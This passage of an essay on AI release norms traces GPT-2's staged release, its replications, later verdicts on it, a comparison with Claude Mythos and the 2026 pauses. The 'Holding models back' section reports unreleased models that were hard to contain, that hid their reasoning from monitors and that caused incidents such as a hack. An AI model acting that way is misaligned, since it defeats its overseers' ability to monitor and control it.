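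By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. NVIDIA's *MegatronLM* had described training a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as GPT-2, on 512 graphics processors, and NVIDIA had published the code.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, built a 1.5B model with little money of his own because Google gave him the expensive computing time free through a research programme. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (Leahy, 2019), he estimated that he had spent about 200 hours and €600–800 on the project, mostly in April and May. He announced that he would publish the model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

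Leahy changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and other researchers. In an *Addendum* he reported that his copy was much weaker than he had thought. On LAMBADA, the last-word test on which lower scores are better, it scored 109.47 against 8.63 for OpenAI's model. Even the smallest GPT-2 did far better than his copy. Leahy believed the faults were easy to fix and that someone could use his model as a shortcut to a better one. Publishing it would also have undermined his new message. His decision not to publish is therefore evidence that the argument for a norm could persuade a sceptic, but it kept little of value from the public.

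The first public copy came from Brown University in August, shortly after OpenAI released the 774M model. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, described how two master's students with no experience of language modelling adapted GROVER's code and trained a 1.5B model. Their model performed similarly to OpenAI's on most of the datasets tested. Google again provided the computing time, which Gokaslan and colleagues valued at about $50,000. That matches Howard's February estimate before he allowed for trial and error. They published the weights, arguing that many others could do the same and that defenders needed strong models to study. They had tried several times to reach GPT-2's creators with technical questions, without success.

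Salesforce followed in September with CTRL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model. Its *Introducing a conditional transformer language model for controllable generation* called CTRL the largest publicly released language model to date. The accompanying paper, *CTRL* (2019), announced the release of several full-sized trained versions. Users could steer CTRL with codes for kinds of text such as news or reviews, which arguably made it more convenient for a propagandist than GPT-2.

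So OpenAI's delay kept a model of this size from the general public for about six months, and from well-equipped laboratories for less. The last stage, from August to November, achieved almost nothing. OpenAI could not have planned the timing well, because it did not know how far others had got in replicating the model. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that they were largely unable to find this out, and recommended that laboratories set up ways to tell one another before publishing.

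Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown students, told MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. He argued that models like GPT-2 were the best tools available for detecting their own output. *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, by Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, gave evidence for this from their own model, GROVER, which identified its own articles with 92% accuracy, while the best other detectors reached 73%.

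OpenAI's later experiments weaken the argument. A detector based on RoBERTa consistently beat one based on a GPT-2 model of equivalent capacity. To train the RoBERTa detector, a researcher needs samples of GPT-2's output more than the model itself, and OpenAI had published samples from all four models in May. Cohen's point is stronger for fine-tuned models. OpenAI had found that fine-tuning made detection harder, and nobody outside the partnerships could fine-tune the 1.5B model to see how an attacker might evade detection.

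### Who followed OpenAI's example

GROVER's developers, at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, released its smaller versions publicly and gave the largest to more than 30 research teams that applied. Rowan Zellers wrote in *Why We Released Grover*, published in The Gradient, that OpenAI's staged release had partly inspired this decision, but he did not accept the case for withholding. The largest GROVER had cost only $35,000 to train, and he thought a serious adversary would build something bigger. He also thought existing models needed too much human labour to keep propaganda on message. He wanted researchers to have the weights so they could study attacks before bigger models arrived.

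Hugging Face, a company that makes language software, limited its release of a chatbot based on GPT-2 and described how people could misuse it. AI21 Labs, a start-up, released only the 345M-parameter version of its text generator, saying this matched the public versions of GROVER and GPT-2. At least one other company was therefore using OpenAI's schedule as a reference point, which is some evidence that a norm was forming.

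Staged release had not become a settled norm by November 2019. The Brown students rejected it outright, and Salesforce published a larger model without waiting for OpenAI to finish. A developer also gives up little by holding back a model when it can point to a rival that has done the same. These cases do not show what any of the companies would have done with a more valuable model.

### Finishing the schedule, and the verdicts of 2019

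When OpenAI released the 1.5B model, it acknowledged that larger models had come out since August. Keeping the model private no longer protected anyone much by then, but OpenAI said it had kept to the schedule to give other developers "a test case of a full staged release process".

The staged release showed that a laboratory could arrange partnerships, publish evidence between stages and complete the process. It did not show whether OpenAI would have stopped, because no finding required it to decide. OpenAI never released GPT-2's training dataset or training code, according to Aaron Gokaslan, the other Brown student, in Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023). He said this was why the students' substitute dataset became a de facto industry standard.

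Outside researchers had already split over the August release. Chip Huyen, an engineer at NVIDIA, told MIT Technology Review that staged release was not particularly useful for a model so easy to replicate, but that it might set a precedent by showing people an alternative. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute, applauded the gradual process but questioned whether it had needed "all the fanfare". Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, which counted OpenAI among its members, called it a useful experiment. Clark, like Huyen, saw value in the precedent. He argued that anyone who built artificial general intelligence would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI had to create them where none existed.

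CSET concluded that researchers had not agreed on firm publication norms in 2019, but that the discussion was a step in the right direction. *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (Crootof, 2019) went further, calling OpenAI a "norm entrepreneur" that had already influenced others, whether or not GPT-2 was dangerous enough to withhold. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, wrote the article in Lawfare with support from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), and consulted Clark and Brundage for it. She found OpenAI's approach too narrow because it concentrated on deliberate misuse and bias. In her view, a fuller assessment would also cover accidents, how permanent a harm might be, whether victims would ever learn of it, and what society loses when researchers do not publish.

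Crootof also addressed EFF's February fear that companies would use safety as a pretext for secrecy. As a safeguard, Crootof proposed that developers disclose what a system can do and why they are withholding it, so that outsiders can judge the reasons and criticise bad ones. OpenAI had done some of this, and its partners' studies gave critics more evidence than the February post had. But OpenAI chose the partners and could block their publications on safety grounds, so outsiders still depended on it for evidence.

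Crootof left open whether the researchers, their institution, an independent board or a government should make such decisions. Zellers had met the same problem in July. His team spent a lot of time checking every applicant for the largest GROVER, and it had written the rules "in a completely unilateral way". He pointed out that another group releasing a larger model the next day might choose quite different rules.

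## How the staged release has been judged since 2020

OpenAI did not repeat the GPT-2 procedure with GPT-3, its next large language model. From 2020 it kept the weights private and offered the model through an API, which receives a user's text over the internet and returns the model's reply. Researchers call this structured access. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, gradual release never caught on. Developers instead settled on testing a model, adding safeguards and then releasing it, either as a service, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT, or as weights anyone could download, as Meta did with LLaMA.

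OpenAI released GPT-2 as a series of increasingly large models, each of which anyone could download. When developers release in stages now, they usually give more people access to a single model over time. If someone had misused the 774M model, OpenAI could have held back the 1.5B model, but it could not have recalled the copies already downloaded. A company that runs a model on its own machines can monitor how people use it, block an account or shut the service down. But outsiders then cannot study or fine-tune the weights without the company's permission, a dependence EFF had objected to in 2019.

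The later schemes therefore owe more to OpenAI's partnerships than to the public stages that gave the release its name.

### Clark's verdict after five years

Clark left OpenAI in December 2020 and co-founded Anthropic, a rival AI company. In June 2024 he revisited the GPT-2 decision in issue 375 of his newsletter, *Import AI* (Clark, 2024). He wrote that every misuse on OpenAI's list had happened, but mostly with much better models and much later than OpenAI had expected, and that the effects had so far been less serious than expected. He thought the most disruptive use of language models was probably one OpenAI had not listed, producing low-grade text to make money online.

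Clark traced the mistake partly to OpenAI having asked what an "evil OpenAI" would do with GPT-2. Few organisations have OpenAI's skill and money, and abuse spread only when services such as ChatGPT made the technology very easy to use. Solaiman and colleagues had expected staged release to hinder mainly attackers of low or moderate ability, but if Clark is right, those attackers could have done little with the raw weights anyway.

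He also thought OpenAI had run too few experiments to justify its warnings. It had warned that people would use GPT-2 to impersonate others, for example, without testing whether they could. He considered Cornell's study of fake news articles more helpful, but its results came out months after the February decision, so OpenAI had no such evidence for any item on its list when it made that decision.

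Clark suspected that OpenAI had provoked people into building and publishing models like GPT-2 by breaking a norm, and that fewer copies would have appeared if it had released the model outright. He made clear that this was conjecture, and his three examples support it unevenly. The Brown students' copy would have had little purpose if the original had been public. But Salesforce designed CTRL to give users more control over the text, and GROVER's developers were studying fake news and kept their own largest model from the general public.

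Clark concluded that nobody can control a technology that gets cheaper as quickly as GPT-2 did, based on a rough calculation. He took a public estimate that GPT-2 cost about $50,000 to train in 2019, and worked out that the same training would cost $250 in 2024. To be conservative, he doubled both figures, to $100,000 and $500. Either way, the cost fell 200-fold in five years, or by a factor of about 2.9 a year. In *GPT-2 five years later* (2024), the programmer Simon Willison put the 2024 cost of training a model of that class even lower, at around $20.

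Falling training costs mean that withholding a model cannot work for long, but OpenAI had promised only a delay. Those falling costs did not end the delay, since other groups copied GPT-2 within months at close to the original cost. At the same rate of decline, withholding can work for longer when a model is expensive to train. A model that cost $100 million to train would still cost $500,000 five years later, which is too much for most hobbyists but not for a government.

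Clark's review made him warier of regulation. He now had doubts about licences for AI developers, rules that would make it harder to release large open models, and a worldwide halt to development, because governments rarely give back powers. In 2019 he had told Congress that he suspected large-scale regulation would become necessary. He still thought it might if models kept improving as he expected, but he was not sure anyone had calculated how much freedom and opportunity would be lost.

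He had forgotten one recommendation in the February post, that governments should monitor the spread and effects of AI and measure its capabilities, but he defended it without reservation as a good idea however the technology developed. It is also directly relevant to the mistakes he had described, which were mostly about timing and scale.

### The dispute over GPT-2's history

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement of principles from early 2025, gives a less generous account of the release. OpenAI wrote that it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people at all mental tasks, to arrive in a single leap. On that view, a laboratory can only practise for the leap by treating current systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", which OpenAI said was how it had treated GPT-2. It now expected steady progress, with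 developers learning how to make the next system safe by studying the current one. It had therefore adopted iterative deployment, releasing systems step by step and learning from their use.

Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and later headed OpenAI's policy research, accused his former employer of rewriting history. In posts quoted by Nolan (2025) in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, he wrote that the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment. He argued that OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, and that none of this depended on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly. He feared that OpenAI's new account put the burden of proof on people who urge caution, and that the company would "just keep shipping" unless they had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

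Brundage's version fits the 2019 documents better. Clark had told Congress that a slow release would let OpenAI watch how people used the technology and revise its view of the threat, which is close to a definition of iterative deployment. In the February post, OpenAI justified caution by pointing to ways people might misuse text generators, and its argument did not depend on a leap to AGI.

But "100% consistent" is an overstatement. In February OpenAI wrote "we are not releasing the trained model", and it did not describe a series of releases until May. OpenAI is right that the episode was partly practice. Clark said in 2019 that whoever built AGI would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research. But people can also practise for a gradual change, so the practice is poor evidence that OpenAI expected a sudden one.

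OpenAI seems to have adjusted its account slightly. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted a version of the statement in which OpenAI "didn't release the model". Another version has "initially didn't release the model", which at least reflects that OpenAI eventually published GPT-2.

The rest of OpenAI's statement only partly supports Brundage's fear about the burden of proof. OpenAI wrote that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise, and that it might restrict a risky system to trusted users or release the system's outputs instead of the system itself. But Brundage worried less about any stated rule than about how the story would affect later decisions. If employees learn that the company's best-known act of caution was a mistake, the next person to propose a delay will have a harder time.

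Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, raised a more practical difficulty with Nolan. Iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models often and changes little each time, and Trager was not convinced that future systems would differ so little from their predecessors. The last step in GPT-2's release was a small change. Readers rated the two largest models' stories almost equally believable, so experience with one was a good guide to the other, though it would have revealed little about a model with quite new abilities.

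Mowshowitz supported iterative deployment for current models but thought OpenAI risked drawing the wrong lesson from GPT-2. He argued that when capabilities grow exponentially, a developer that waits for visible harm will respond too late, so it must sometimes be cautious about a model that turns out to be harmless. GPT-2 did turn out to be harmless, but nobody knew that in February 2019, and he thought it was hindsight to call OpenAI's caution silly.

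He added that iterative deployment is worthwhile only if developers use it partly "to figure out when to stop". By that standard the GPT-2 release was incomplete, because OpenAI never said what finding would have made it keep the largest model private. Mowshowitz also judged the release too generously in one respect. He wrote that OpenAI had tested whether the model was harmless while still able to turn it off. OpenAI could have done that with a hosted service, but not with weights that anyone could download. His own distinction between open and closed deployment reflects this difference, since a developer can be bolder with a closed system because it has better options if something goes wrong.

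Clark and Mowshowitz agree that people are bad at predicting when an AI risk will arrive. Clark concludes that a prediction is weak grounds for strict policies now, while Mowshowitz concludes that developers have to accept some false alarms. Their positions conflict less than they seem to, because Clark was thinking mainly of laws, which he believes are hard to undo, whereas a laboratory can end its own delay at any time.

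### The comparison with Claude Mythos

In spring 2026 Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to organisations that would use it to find and fix weaknesses in software. People soon compared the decision with GPT-2's staged release.

| | GPT-2 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Feared misuse | Deceptive and abusive text in bulk | Cyberattacks |
| Evidence at the announcement | Samples of writing | Thousands of serious software flaws |
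| Restricted access | Largest models for selected research groups | One model for 11 partners and over 40 other organisations |
| General release | Weights, after nine months | Paid access with safeguards, after about two months |

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, saw the staged release as a publicity technique. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he pointed out that Clark and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had co-written OpenAI's 2019 post. He accused them of "running literally the same play for seven years" by frightening people, enjoying the media interest and eventually releasing the model. Anthropic's valuation had jumped after the Mythos announcement, and two months later anyone could pay to use the model.

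The sequence of events does not prove the charge. The Decoder reported at the time of the announcement that Anthropic already planned to develop safeguards on a less risky model and then release Mythos-class models widely. A release two months later fits that plan as well as it fits Marcus's theory. Willison, whom The Decoder quoted, thought calling a model too dangerous to release was a great way to build buzz, but expected the caution was justified in this case.

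Anthropic also had much better evidence than OpenAI had in 2019. Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine by connecting to it. It also found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, and wrote a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. In Anthropic's tests on weaknesses in the Firefox browser, Mythos produced 181 working exploits, while the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced two in several hundred attempts. Other programmers can examine a flaw and confirm that it is real, but nobody could check in the same way whether GPT-2 would make disinformation cheaper.

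Replication is a better reason for scepticism. In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, Marcus argued that models with public weights could already do a fair amount of what Mythos did, on simplified versions of the task. He also called Mythos only incrementally better than recent models. That fits its score for reproducing known flaws, which rose from 66.6% to 83.1%, but not the Firefox result.

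Even a short delay was useful in this case because the people who maintain OpenBSD or Firefox can fix a flaw before attackers learn of it, whereas no vendor can fix fake text, as EFF had objected in 2019. But as Clark noted in his newsletter the day before the announcement, an AI that finds weaknesses for defenders can easily do the same for attackers. He had made a similar argument to Congress in 2019 about the tools behind deepfakes.

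### Holding models back in November 2026

By the end of 2026, people inside the companies were worried about more than misuse. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. The models had been hard to contain in internal tests, and some had hidden their reasoning from the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future models in-house, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

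The greatest difference from 2019 is that unreleased models have now caused incidents themselves, including a hack of Hugging Face, the company that had followed OpenAI's example with its own chatbot that year. GPT-2 did nothing until someone ran it and asked for text, so keeping the weights private prevented misuse as long as nobody else had an equivalent. Withholding a model from the public does not remove the danger that it will cause such an incident itself. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility begins in training.

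Six days later, Amodei described steps that Anthropic had taken at several points in a model's life. It had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It had also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. After training any model that advanced the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using that model in research to make later models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). OpenAI, by contrast, had already finished training GPT-2 when it began to consider how to release it.

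The companies still face the problem of replication. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He used these figures to show that a six-week pause was a substantial sacrifice. They also show that a competitor could soon catch up if it did not slow down too.

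Suspicion about motives has returned as well. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public less than two weeks before the pause, and Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that they rose on the news. The rise does little to explain why Anthropic acted, but investors evidently did not regard the pause as a serious loss.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and others copy it. This is close to what Clark told Congress in 2019 about creating norms through OpenAI's own actions. Unlike Clark, Amodei also described how the copying happens. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. His account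 rests on his own experience and not a systematic study, but competition for recruits gives companies a reason to follow that nobody had offered for GPT-2.

Amodei no longer relies on example alone. He proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators working within the companies, and would limit how fast AI could be used to improve itself. In 2019 Clark asked Congress mainly for measurement and funding, and in 2024 he was reluctant to give governments much more power than that.
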